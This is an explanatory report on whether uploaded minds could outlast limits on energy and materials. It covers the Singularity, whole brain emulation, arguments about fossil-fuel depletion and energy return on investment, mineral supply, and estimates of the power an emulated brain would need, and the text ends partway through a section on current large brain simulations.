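# Could Uploaded Minds Outlast Limits on Energy and Materials?

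## What the Singularity, mind uploading and cloud existence are

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes technical change too fast or too deep for people to foresee what follows. Some forecasts of it also predict mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer that runs it. The person would go on living as software, most likely in a data centre. Data centres need electricity and a steady supply of new parts, so critics argue that such a life would end when industrial civilisation ran short of either. Defenders reply that machines could recycle their own materials and collect solar power in orbit.

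The two predictions are separate, though, and a shortage of energy would bear on them differently.

### The Singularity

The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and the machine that starts it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

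The argument for an intelligence explosion, as the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructs it in *The Singularity*, depends heavily on a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, the improvements keep compounding, but it might not hold. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …) to a level only about 21% above the starting point, which is too little for an explosion.

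Computing speed might also grow explosively. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (who later dropped it) in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are programs, each doubling speeds them up too, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers points out that finite energy alone would rule this out. But speed might still rise to the limit set by physics, and there is little reason to think the human brain is anywhere near that limit.

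The word "Singularity" in this sense comes from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes it as the point at which people must discard their old models of the future because something cleverer than people is driving events. He compares this change with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would be another such jump, and less intelligent minds would struggle to predict what came next.

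The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which emphasizes accelerating technical change in general. His forecast also depends on an estimate of when engineers will be able to copy a whole human brain in software, which is one link between the Singularity and uploading.

(Usage is a mess. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself. It is clearer to keep "Singularity" for the period and "intelligence explosion" for the feedback process that might bring it on.)

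### Why uploading is a different matter

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become very closely linked to their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Uploading is not on the list, and a Singularity could happen in any of these ways without anyone being uploaded.

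There could also be a world with millions of uploaded people and no intelligence explosion. An accurate copy of a brain is about as clever as the original, and making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it cleverer. Chalmers makes this point by saying that brain emulation is not obviously an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

The singularity and mind uploading could each help bring about the other. Uploaded researchers on fast hardware, or in large numbers, might speed up the invention of something smarter than themselves, and engineers might modify them. In the other direction, Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core eventually. These links are a reason to expect the two together, but they are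 still separate ideas. A proof that uploaded minds must run out of electricity, for example, wouldn't settle whether machines had gone through an intelligence explosion beforehand.

### Scan, model, run

The usual proposed route to uploading is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the inner causal workings of a particular brain. "Whole" is a little loose, since *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons. The work has three steps.

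The first step in uploading a mind is to scan the brain, which present methods destroy in the process. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of a mouse brain would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes) before compression, and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre. Because wiring alone doesn't determine how neurons behave, researchers also want recordings of activity from living brains.

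Chalmers describes gentler procedures, such as replacing neurons one at a time with tiny devices that have learned to imitate them, or using a scanner that leaves the original unharmed, but nobody has built either the devices or the scanner.

The next step is to turn the map into a model. Each neuron needs a rule for how it responds to its inputs, and each connection needs a strength. In the simplest common rule, "leaky integrate-and-fire", a neuron adds up incoming signals while the running total leaks away, and it fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed rules follow the separate ion channels in the cell's membrane. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. One well-known model of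 the fruit fly brain handled this by giving every neuron the same properties and multiplying every connection count by a single constant, which the modellers found by trial and error. This crude approach still reproduced some feeding and grooming circuits. Fly brains vary little between individuals, and their function depends mostly on their wiring. In the mammalian cortex more depends on learning, so a modeller who wanted to preserve a particular person would presumably need to capture these details more accurately.

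The computer then has to run the model, stepping all the equations forward together while giving the simulated brain sensory input and a body to move. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how this was done for a simulated fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes simulated tastes and touches to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and moves a simulated body accordingly. The company's engineers chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand.

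Nobody has uploaded a human being, and Mineault says "we have not uploaded flies" either. Animal research has so far produced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the largest brain map to date. It has also produced Eon's virtual fly, which has roughly 140,000 simplified neurons that can guide it to food, but it largely lacks learning.

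### An emulation is not an impression

A program can act like a person without containing anything like that person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call such a program a simulation, because it matches the outputs without reproducing their causes. They reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the outputs through the same inner workings. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible, because the diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. An emulation would have the memory trace itself, or could report that there was none.

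The distinction also matters for energy use, because an imitation only has to get a person's words right, while an emulation has to compute the brain activity that produces them, at least neuron by neuron. The energy used by a chatbot that talks like someone's grandmother therefore can't be used to estimate how much an emulation of her would need.

Philosophers dispute whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person or a copy. The debate over energy and materials arises only if uploading works, so this report assumes that it does.

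### Cloud existence and what it needs

Cloud existence is the life of an uploaded mind on shared servers that others power, repair and replace. Within limits, a living body finds its own food and heals its own cuts, but a server does not power or repair itself, so the mind on it depends on whoever does.

An uploaded mind needs electricity for as long as it thinks. It needs cooling, because practically all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat, and a chip that cannot shed its heat fails. It also needs the chips themselves and durable storage, since ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes out.

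It needs networks too, for a reason that is easy to miss. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain, with simplified neurons, would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single top-end graphics processor can do the arithmetic fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes, so the mouse would have to be spread over four to seven of them, all trading signals as it thinks. At the scale of mammals, memory and the links between chips are tighter bottlenecks than raw calculating speed. (What a human brain would take is a much more contested figure.)

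Finally, a technician or a robot has to maintain all this. Either one needs spare parts, which come from factories that depend on mines and power stations.

### Energy and power, stocks and flows

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which something uses or supplies it. A watt is one joule of energy per second. A server that draws one kilowatt uses 24 kilowatt-hours of energy in a day and 8,760 in a year. A mind that hopes to live indefinitely needs power continuously, so no fixed store of energy would be enough.

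Where the power comes from then makes a large difference. Oil is a stock: there is a fixed amount, and whatever people burn today is gone tomorrow. At constant use, the time it lasts is just the size of the stock *S* divided by the yearly use *U*. If use grows by a fraction *g* each year, the time shrinks to

ln(1 + *gS*/*U*) / *g*

where *U* is now the use at the start. A stock that would last 1,000 years at a constant rate lasts about 114 years if use grows by 3% a year.

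Sunlight is a flow, so using it today leaves no less for tomorrow, but only a limited amount arrives each second. That limit caps the size of an activity rather than ending it, as running out of a stock would. If the available flow is 1,000 times present use and demand grows 3% a year, demand reaches the limit in about 230 years. Growth then has to stop, but use can continue at that level for as long as the flow lasts.

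In practice the two are linked, because turning sunlight into electricity requires panels, which are made of materials that come from stocks and wear out. Unlike oil, which is used up when burned, those materials remain when the equipment fails. The copper in a dead server is still copper, though it may be hard to recover.

### Arrival, size and survival

"Could uploaded minds outlast limits on energy and materials?" turns out to have three questions inside it, and they can have different answers.

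Chalmers counts resource shortages among the possible "defeaters" of a Singularity, circumstances that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones, and notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because they run out of something, such as energy. But Chalmers thinks foreseeable energy supplies would probably be enough for many generations of smarter-than-human machines, which could then find more. Vinge sketched what a failed Singularity would look like. Hardware stops improving because nobody manages to automate the design work, the machines are very powerful but nothing ever wakes up, and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress. A shortage of power or chips could also stop hardware from improving.

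Because energy is finite, there would surely be some limit to the size of a Singularity, but its significance depends on how high it is. A limit a million times above human thought would be little comfort to anyone who feared a Singularity, while one only slightly above human thought would hardly leave room for one.

Once uploaded life exists, it would need energy and materials for much longer than an intelligence explosion would. The explosion might need only years or decades of plentiful energy, which a stock of fuel might cover. No stock of fuel could cover Vinge's most hopeful scenario, which includes immortality, or at least a life as long as the universe can support. A power cut alone would only pause an uploaded mind whose state was safely stored. To end that mind, the shortage would have to last until the stored copies decayed or nobody was left who could build a machine to run them.

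## The argument that uploaded minds depend on cheap energy

Some critics of the Singularity think that uploaded minds would not last even if uploading worked. Step by step, the case goes like this:

1. An uploaded mind needs a working data centre for as long as it lives.
2. Data centres need mines, smelters, chip factories and transport, and this industrial system uses a great deal of energy.
3. The industrial system runs on cheap fossil fuel.
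4. The supply of fossil fuel will decline.
5. Nothing else will replace it at the same scale and cost in time.
6. So the industrial system will shrink, the data centres will stop, and uploaded life will end.

None of the critics below makes the full six-step argument. The list combines arguments that different writers made for different purposes. Most of them were writing about the Singularity or economic growth, and treated uploading as a side issue, if they mentioned it at all.

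### From an uploaded mind to a steelworks

The journalist Andrew Nikiforuk, who has covered the oil and gas industry for nearly 20 years, comes closest to the case of uploaded minds in *Ray Kurzweil, Evangelist of Techno-Immortality* (2024). He writes that eternal life would take energy "on a vampiric scale". He argues that it would take many nuclear and gas plants just to keep people like Kurzweil running as software, and that revolution and famine would probably shut the uploads down in the end.

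Nikiforuk doesn't estimate how much power one uploaded mind would use, and the size of the fleet depends on that figure. Nuclear plants don't burn fossil fuel either, so this version of the argument still needs a reason why people couldn't keep building them. But the argument's starting point, that a mind on a server needs the server to work, is hard to dispute.

The physicist Richard Jones (2008), in *Our faith in technology*, explains why a server depends on so much energy and material. Energy use in Britain rose from about 20 gigajoules per person per year in 1800 to 175 in the 2000s, equivalent to more than four tonnes of oil. A lot of energy goes into making materials. By Jones's figures, a tonne of cement takes about an eighth of a tonne of oil, a tonne of steel about four fifths, and a tonne of aluminium nearly four tonnes. Jones also rejects the idea that computing belongs to a new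 "weightless" economy. Britain's computing and communications industry was responsible for about as much carbon dioxide as aviation, and Google put its data centres near cheap, reliable power for much the same reason aluminium companies put smelters there.

Jones adds that if a shortage of resources or runaway climate change brought society down, it would also abruptly end Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Jones sees Moore's law as a target that the chip industry coordinates to meet, so it can't continue without the industry.

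The argument is conditional, though, because Jones leaves open whether anything can replace the fossil fuel that industry depends on. Jones thinks collapse is possible, but that solar energy might avoid it. Solar is the only renewable source that could realistically support a large industrial society. In 2008 it was too expensive, and nobody could make the equipment on anything like the scale required, but nanotechnology might change that.

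Kurt Cobb (2008), in *The singularity: The fantasy and its effect*, is much less open about it. Cobb, who writes about resource depletion, thinks people confuse technology with the cheap energy that runs it. In Cobb's view, without that energy most people could not have afforded the machines, and society could not have put so many people to work inventing new ones. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's energy when Cobb wrote, and they still supply about 80%.

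According to *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, a post on the energy blog Do the Math, nobody has yet built a major dam, nuclear plant, wind turbine or solar panel without relying mainly on fossil fuels. This only describes how people have built things so far. The first coal mines ran on muscle and timber, and coal still outgrew both. The post also says the dependence is not a problem in itself, provided the new sources return much more energy than it takes to build them.

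### Peak oil and energy descent

Nobody disputes that fossil fuels are finite. The argument is about when supply will fall and what happens then.

Peak oil is the point at which oil production reaches its maximum and starts to decline. It is different from running out. Companies drill the big, easy fields first, so what remains is deeper, more remote or harder to extract, and production can fall while there is still plenty of oil in the ground. In 2008 Cobb wrote that fossil fuels were heading for depletion faster than anyone had anticipated. Output of conventional oil did stop growing at about that time. But total output kept rising, mostly because American companies learned to extract oil from shale, so Cobb's warning was roughly right about the old kind of oil and wrong about the total. (Shale has its own weakness, since the output of a typical well falls by about 90% in three years.)

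A later version of the warning, *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. It predicts that oil production will decline before 2040 and may never again reach its November 2018 level, and that gas and coal will last somewhat longer. The writer considers an energy descent, meaning a lasting fall in the energy available to society, more than 85% likely within decades.

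The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, builds its scenarios mainly around how much oil people would want, not around shortages. According to the Institute for Energy Research, a US advocacy group, oil demand in the IEA's 2025 scenarios either peaks around 2030 at about 102 million barrels a day and slowly declines, or grows to 113 million by 2050. Policy and electric car sales account for much of the difference. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* notes that the agency does not regard any of these scenarios as a forecast. Their focus on demand also makes them fairly weak evidence about geological limits on supply.

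The world ran short of oil in 2026 because of a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a sea passage that carries much of the world's supply. The crisis showed how badly industry still depends on oil, but it has no bearing on how much is left. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that many governments responded by treating electrification as a matter of energy security, and that the International Energy Agency (IEA) now thinks the world's carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. However, *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) points out that fossil fuel demand falls only incrementally in four of the agency's five scenarios.

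Oil use could decline because oil has become scarce or because people have switched to something they prefer. The production curve might look the same in both cases, but only scarcity would threaten the servers that run uploaded minds.

### Why critics fear a cliff

It takes energy to get energy. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy spent to obtain it. If a well delivers 20 barrels' worth of energy for every barrel's worth spent on drilling and pumping, its EROI is 20. One of the 20 has to go back into getting more oil, which leaves 19 for everything else. In general the share left over is

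(EROI − 1) / EROI

For solar panels and other equipment that takes a lot of energy up front, people often use energy payback time instead, which is how long the equipment must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. If output is steady and nearly all the energy goes in at the start, EROI is the equipment's lifetime divided by its payback time.

| EROI | Share left for other uses | Total output needed to leave 100 units | Payback time, if the source lasts 30 years |
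|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 105 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 80% | 125 | 6 years |
| 2 | 50% | 200 | 15 years |
| 1.1 | 9% | 1,100 | 27 years |

EROI can fall from 20 to 5 with little effect on society. But a fall from 2 to 1.1 takes away most of the energy left for other uses, and the energy industry would have to become more than five times larger to make up for it. This steep loss at low EROI is the cliff. A society that tracked only its total energy production might not see it coming, because the total could keep rising while the useful remainder shrank.

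According to a projection that peak-oil writers often use, the oil industry now spends about 15% of its energy output on getting more oil and will spend half by 2050. Its energy return on investment (EROI) would fall from 6.7 to 2. In a similar estimate for natural gas, the share rises from 6% to 24%, and EROI falls from about 17 to about 4. That would be a serious loss, but gas would remain well above the break-even EROI of 1.

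A society falls off the cliff, though, only if its energy sources taken together have a very low EROI. An individual fuel can return less energy than went into it and still be worth making, as long as the input energy is plentiful and the product is convenient. Hydrogen made with electricity, for example, always returns less energy than was used to make it. An oil company with cheap solar power could reasonably keep pumping at an EROI too low to sustain a whole civilisation.

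### Can solar power pay for itself?

The depletion argument therefore depends heavily on how much energy solar power returns for the energy put into it. Life-cycle studies of recent silicon panels generally find that they take about a year to return that energy, or somewhat longer in cloudy countries. A panel that takes one year and lasts 30 has an EROI of about 30.

Critics object that such figures leave too much out. A panel also needs wiring, a grid and some way to store energy for the night, and one could count the factory buildings, or even the workers' food and housing. Published values differ mainly because researchers draw this boundary in different places, and the dispute continues. Age of Transformation, a site about social and energy change, accuses people who expect an inevitable energy descent from renewables of ignoring the best research on EROI. But if everything left out tripled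 the payback time, from one year to three, the EROI would be 10, and 90% of the energy would still be available for other uses. For the EROI to fall to 2, the extras would have to take 14 times as much energy as the panel itself.

In *Robots vs Relocalists* (2010), the computer scientist Stuart Staniford answered John Michael Greer, a writer on industrial decline, who had argued that it makes no sense to spend scarce resources on machines in a world short of everything except people. Staniford imagines two societies with the same amount of land and no fossil fuel. One consists of vegetarian gardeners. Their crops store about 1% of the sunlight as usable food, and their muscles turn about 20% of the food energy into work, so 0.2% of the sunlight becomes work. The other consists entirely of intelligent machines. Their solar panels capture 10% of the sunlight, the grid loses 6.5% of that, and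 electric motors turn 85% of the rest into work, so about 8% of the sunlight becomes work. The machines get 40 times as much work from the same land.

Several readers replied that Staniford had counted only the energy to run things. People produce more people, whereas somebody has to manufacture new panels and robots. This is a good objection, but it has to be a very large one to change the result. With a 40-fold advantage, the machines could spend 97.5% of their energy on upkeep before they were down to the gardeners' level. (The gardeners have upkeep too, as Staniford pointed out, since they feed children and old people who do little work.)

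A society of uploaded minds would be a lot like the society of machines, so the calculation is a fairly direct answer to the claim that such a society must run short of energy once the oil is gone. It assumes that the machines can make every part they need and that the solar panels are already in place. Building those panels is a separate problem. If a solar industry had to power its own expansion, the share of its output that went into new panels would be roughly its growth rate times the payback time. At 25% growth a year, that is a quarter of the output if the payback time is one year, and all of it if the payback time is four years.

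### Whether the replacement can come in time

Does total energy have to shrink because fossil fuels are finite? As a matter of physics, no. A reply in the LessWrong forum discussion *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* compares the roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth with human energy use of less than 20. Even if panels turned only a tenth of the light they caught into electricity, they would need to catch about one part in 850 of that. (Much of the sunlight never reaches the ground, and most of the rest falls on the sea, but there is a lot of room to spare.)

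The more serious claim is about how quickly other energy sources can replace fossil fuels. Fossil fuels provide 80% of supply, so other sources would at first have to grow four times as fast as fossil fuels decline to keep the total level. A decline of 2% a year would require growth of 8%. Renewable energy grew by almost 5% a year between 2009 and 2019, which would offset a decline of only about 1.25%.

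*The great energy descent* gives reasons to expect delays. A mine takes 7 to 15 years to go from exploration to production, a nuclear plant takes 10 to 15 years, and past energy transitions took 50 to 70 years. So far, new energy sources have mostly added to the old ones. Current Affairs' *Dirty Lies About Clean Energy* finds few provable cases in which alternative energy replaced readily available fossil fuel.

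Recent figures are better for the defenders but don't settle the matter. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that solar power met more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025, more than any other source. Natural gas came second, so fossil fuel use was still growing. Sales of electric cars rose by over 20% to more than 20 million, about one new car in four, and renewables reduced China's use of coal for power.

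The shift has gone much further in electricity. The LessWrong reply cites 632 gigawatts of new generating capacity in a single year, all but 47 of them renewable, and says China's factories can make about a terawatt of solar panels a year. For the past five to ten years, daytime solar power has cost less than any other source of electricity nearly everywhere, even without subsidies. Home solar systems with batteries cost less than half as much in Australia as in the United States, largely because the permit and installation rules are simpler. The queue for a grid connection is the usual cause of delays to new plants. The same writer, though an optimist, thinks running a grid entirely on renewables would still be unrealistically hard and expensive in places without plenty of hydroelectric or geothermal power.

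Evans reports that, in the IEA's outlook for 2026, renewables become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s. If oil production began to fall steeply in the early 2030s, renewables would not reach that position until about a decade later.

But totals of this kind make the job look harder than it is. A petrol engine turns perhaps a quarter of the energy in its fuel into motion. With Staniford's figures for batteries and motors (90% and 85%), an electric vehicle converts about three quarters. So about 33 units of electricity can replace 100 units of petrol, and a country that switched to electric cars would record a fall in energy use without anyone travelling less. The IEA's new outlook puts a strong focus for the first time on measuring "useful energy", the energy that actually does something for people. An energy descent is a good deal less likely when measured in useful energy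 than in raw fuel.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about economics. *The great energy descent* reports an exchange with Dave Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that plans how to feed people through global disasters. Denkenberger thinks any solution already on the market will grow fast enough, because a shortage would make it enormously profitable. The post's writer replies that energy prices cannot rise without limit. Some studies find that a recession follows when energy costs reach about 10% of GDP, and a recession makes it harder to pay for mines, smelters and power plants with long payback times. So far, the shock of 2026 fits Denkenberger's view better, since expensive oil pushed countries towards electrification. But one crisis that began with a blocked sea route is a poor test of the effects of decades of decline.

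### The parts of industry that still need fossil fuels

Only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use reaches them as electricity. A data centre can run on electricity alone, but many of its suppliers are harder to electrify.

One is steel. Staniford told a reader that a solar-powered society could make iron pipes with electric arc furnaces. That works for scrap, which only has to melt, but iron ore also contains oxygen, which steelmakers normally remove with carbon from coal. Hydrogen can also remove it but costs more. Producers of silicon for chips and solar panels likewise use carbon to strip the oxygen out of quartz, although some of that carbon can come from charcoal. Cement plants need very high temperatures, and plastics use oil and gas as raw material.

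Freight also depends heavily on oil. *The great energy descent* puts that dependence at 98% for trucks, planes and ships. Batteries are far heavier than diesel for the same energy, which matters most over long distances. Even so, truck makers now sell electric models with a range of 300 to 400 kilometres, and railways can run on overhead wires. Long-distance ships and aircraft have no such easy option. They could burn fuels made with electricity, but much of the energy would be lost. After all the conversions, hydrogen delivers only about 38% of the energy that went into it.

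Nearly all of these have a known substitute that costs more or wastes energy, so the objection is about price. Higher prices would hurt makers of cheap, heavy goods like cement much more than makers of chips. A data centre processor can sell for thousands of dollars and weighs very little, so its manufacturer could pay double for freight and raw silicon and barely change the price. Chipmakers would be in trouble if the rest of the economy, which pays for the roads, the ports and most of the chips, could not afford the increase.

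### Whether there are enough minerals

Solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and power lines need a lot of metal, and they wear out, so some critics call them "rebuildable" instead of renewable. *The great energy descent* describes a possible vicious circle in which less energy leads to less mining, then to fewer panels and turbines, and then to even less energy.

The best-known calculation is by the geologist Simon Michaux, who worked out for the Geological Survey of Finland in 2021 what it would take to replace the whole fossil fuel system. He calculated that it would require about 221,600 new power stations, compared with the roughly 46,400 that existed in 2018, and more minerals than mining could supply in a few decades. The number of stations is less alarming than it looks, because the average solar farm is so small that it takes 213 of them to match one average coal plant.

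The estimate of mineral needs depends heavily on the assumption that batteries would store about a month's worth of electricity to get through the winter. Critics of the calculation would build more solar panels and wind turbines than a sunny month requires, connect distant regions with long power lines, and store about two days' worth, which would reduce the battery capacity needed by a factor of 14. Much of the storage could also come from pumping water up to reservoirs when power is plentiful and letting it run back down through turbines. The Australian engineer Andrew Blakers has mapped suitable sites away from rivers and found about 100 times as many as the world would need.

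The US Geological Survey has put the world's identified lithium at 89 million tonnes. At about 6 kilograms per electric car, that would be enough for over 14 billion cars, about ten times as many as there are now. Not all of it is worth mining at present prices, but there is no sign of an absolute shortage, and sodium batteries, which need no lithium, are already on sale for storing grid power.

Copper is more of a worry. Average ore now contains only about 0.5% copper, so a mine has to process around 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. In Chile, which has a large part of the world's reserves, the mines used 46% more energy in 2013 than in 2003 but produced only 30% more copper, so the energy needed per tonne rose by about 12%. At that rate, the energy per tonne would double in about 60 years. That would be a real burden, but a gradual one. Aluminium, which is far more abundant, can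 replace copper in many uses, and recycling would also help.

The ground probably contains enough metal, but it is more doubtful that companies can open mines quickly enough. Each mine takes a long time to open, and data centres compete with the energy transition for some of the same metals.

### From less energy to no uploaded minds

An energy descent, if it happened, wouldn't necessarily end uploaded life. If the world's energy supply fell by half, it would be roughly where it was around 1980, when chip factories already existed. A smaller and poorer industrial system might keep some data centres running for a very long time. The conclusion that uploaded life must end depends on there being a minimum size below which an industrial system can't make computers at all, and the critics don't say what that size is.

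*The great energy descent* describes ways in which a decline could do more damage than the lost energy alone. It predicts sudden shocks, such as a financial crash when growth stops, or a country keeping its resources for itself. Chip-making depends on suppliers in many countries, so a breakdown in trade could stop it even if there were plenty of electricity. The post also considers scenarios in which the descent comes early enough to prevent advanced AI from being developed. An early descent could prevent uploading too.

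Nikiforuk also raises the possibility that people with bodies might object. If energy were scarce, data centre operators would be competing for it with homes and hospitals, and Nikiforuk asks whether immortals should be allowed to use more than mortals. Rich uploaded minds might outbid everyone else, at least until people nearby cut off their power. How much people would resent uploaded minds presumably depends on how much power each one used.

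## How much power an uploaded mind would need

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over a year it uses 175 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a small refrigerator. An uploaded mind would use far more on present computers, with estimates running from a few hundred watts to several times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The estimates vary this much mostly because nobody knows how much of a brain's biology a computer would have to copy.

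### Where the 20 watts go

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, examines the brain's energy budget in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. One calculation, from a seminar by Karlheinz Meier, starts with 100 billion neurons that each fire about once a second. Each firing, or "spike", takes 10⁻¹⁰ joules, so the spikes need 10 watts. The signals arrive at about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse handles about one signal a second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal, which adds another 10 watts.

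Measurements of metabolism show that neurons use 28% of the brain's energy to hold their resting voltage, and supporting cells use another 10% for the same purpose. Spikes use only about 13%. Since so much energy goes to upkeep, it makes sense that demanding tasks use little more energy than rest. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) puts the difference at only 5%.

The brain's energy supply also limits how often its neurons can fire. If they fired more than about three times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain gets. Most are therefore silent at any given moment, and a program can save a lot of computation by skipping them.

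### How many operations a brain takes

The power a computer needs, in watts, is the number of operations it performs per second divided by the number it can perform per joule. Engineers can measure the operations per joule, but the number of operations per second needed to emulate a brain is harder to determine.

Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and quote a range for a human brain of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, from the roadmap by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The low figure is for a model that treats whole groups of neurons as single units, which hardly counts as emulation if an emulation has to work neuron by neuron. A network of individual spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a model of the electrical activity inside each neuron about 10²². The 10³⁰ figure is for a model that also tracks how protein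 complexes are distributed inside the cells. Memory would also be a problem at the top of the range, where the roadmap's highest estimate is nearly 90,000 times the world's total digital storage in 2025.

Zanichelli and colleagues made two estimates of their own. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion need at most 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments and models the ion channels in each with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. At about 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, the neurons need roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

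The synapses can cost more than the neurons, because there are over a thousand times as many. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion of them, and the program updates every one each tenth of a millisecond. Even at one operation per update, that comes to 10¹⁸ operations per second. An event-driven program instead updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. With one signal a second and ten operations per signal, the total falls to 10¹⁵. (Real savings would be smaller in densely connected networks that fire a lot, since the program also has to keep track of all the events.)

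By these estimates, one modern graphics processor (GPU) could run a fly's brain. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but one no more powerful than xAI's Colossus, whose original 100,000 chips could in theory do about 10²⁰ operations per second.

However, both cases leave out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so the emulated person could not form new memories. They also omit glial cells and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions. A model with hundreds of compartments per neuron would need proportionally more power. Simulating individual atoms looks unrealistic even for a single neuron.

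### From operations to watts

NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs give a peak speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 trillion operations per joule. This is a manufacturer's peak figure, but Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists a similar 1.4 trillion for the older H100 chip.

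The number of operations a computer can do per joule depends heavily on the precision of its arithmetic. NVIDIA's data centre would do over four times as many per joule on 8-bit numbers. Scientific supercomputers usually work with 64-bit numbers, and the most efficient one in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) does only 73 billion operations per joule.

Here is what 1.6 trillion operations per joule implies for one mind and for a population about the size of the world's:

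| Operations per second | What the figure represents | Power for one mind | Power for eight billion minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Groups of neurons, or simple neurons with event-driven synapses | 625 watts | 5 terawatts |
| 10¹⁸ | Individual spiking neurons | 625 kilowatts | 5,000 terawatts |
| 10²⁰ | Peak speed of the original Colossus | 62.5 megawatts | 500,000 terawatts |
| 10²² | Electrical activity inside each neuron | 6.25 gigawatts | 50 million terawatts |
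| 10³⁰ | Distribution of protein complexes | 625,000 terawatts | 5 × 10¹⁵ terawatts |

On the lowest estimate, running uploads of everyone alive would take about a quarter of the world's present energy use. If each mind needed 10¹⁸ operations per second, they would take over 250 times present use, which is 3% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 10³⁰ operations per second, a single mind would need nearly four times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and eight billion minds would need the power output of 13 suns.

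Whether it would take nuclear plants to keep a few rich immortals alive, as critics suggest, therefore depends heavily on which row of the table is right. A one-gigawatt reactor could run 1.6 million minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, or 1,600 at 10¹⁸. At 10²², each person would need about six reactors.

AI chips are also becoming more energy-efficient, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), doubling their efficiency about every two years. At that rate, the mind that needs 625 kilowatts now would need 20 watts in about 31 years. That is a long time to extrapolate, and one source of past gains is nearly used up. Chip designers have already cut common AI number formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little room to go further.

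### What large brain simulations use now

Dividing operations by a chip's peak efficiency assumes that the chip can work at its peak. In brain simulations it comes nowhere near.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that TOP500 (2026) ranks as the fastest in the world. The simulation used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, each with two processors. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) gives each processor's power as 690 watts, so the processors would draw about 25 megawatts at their rated power. Memory, networking and cooling would add to that.

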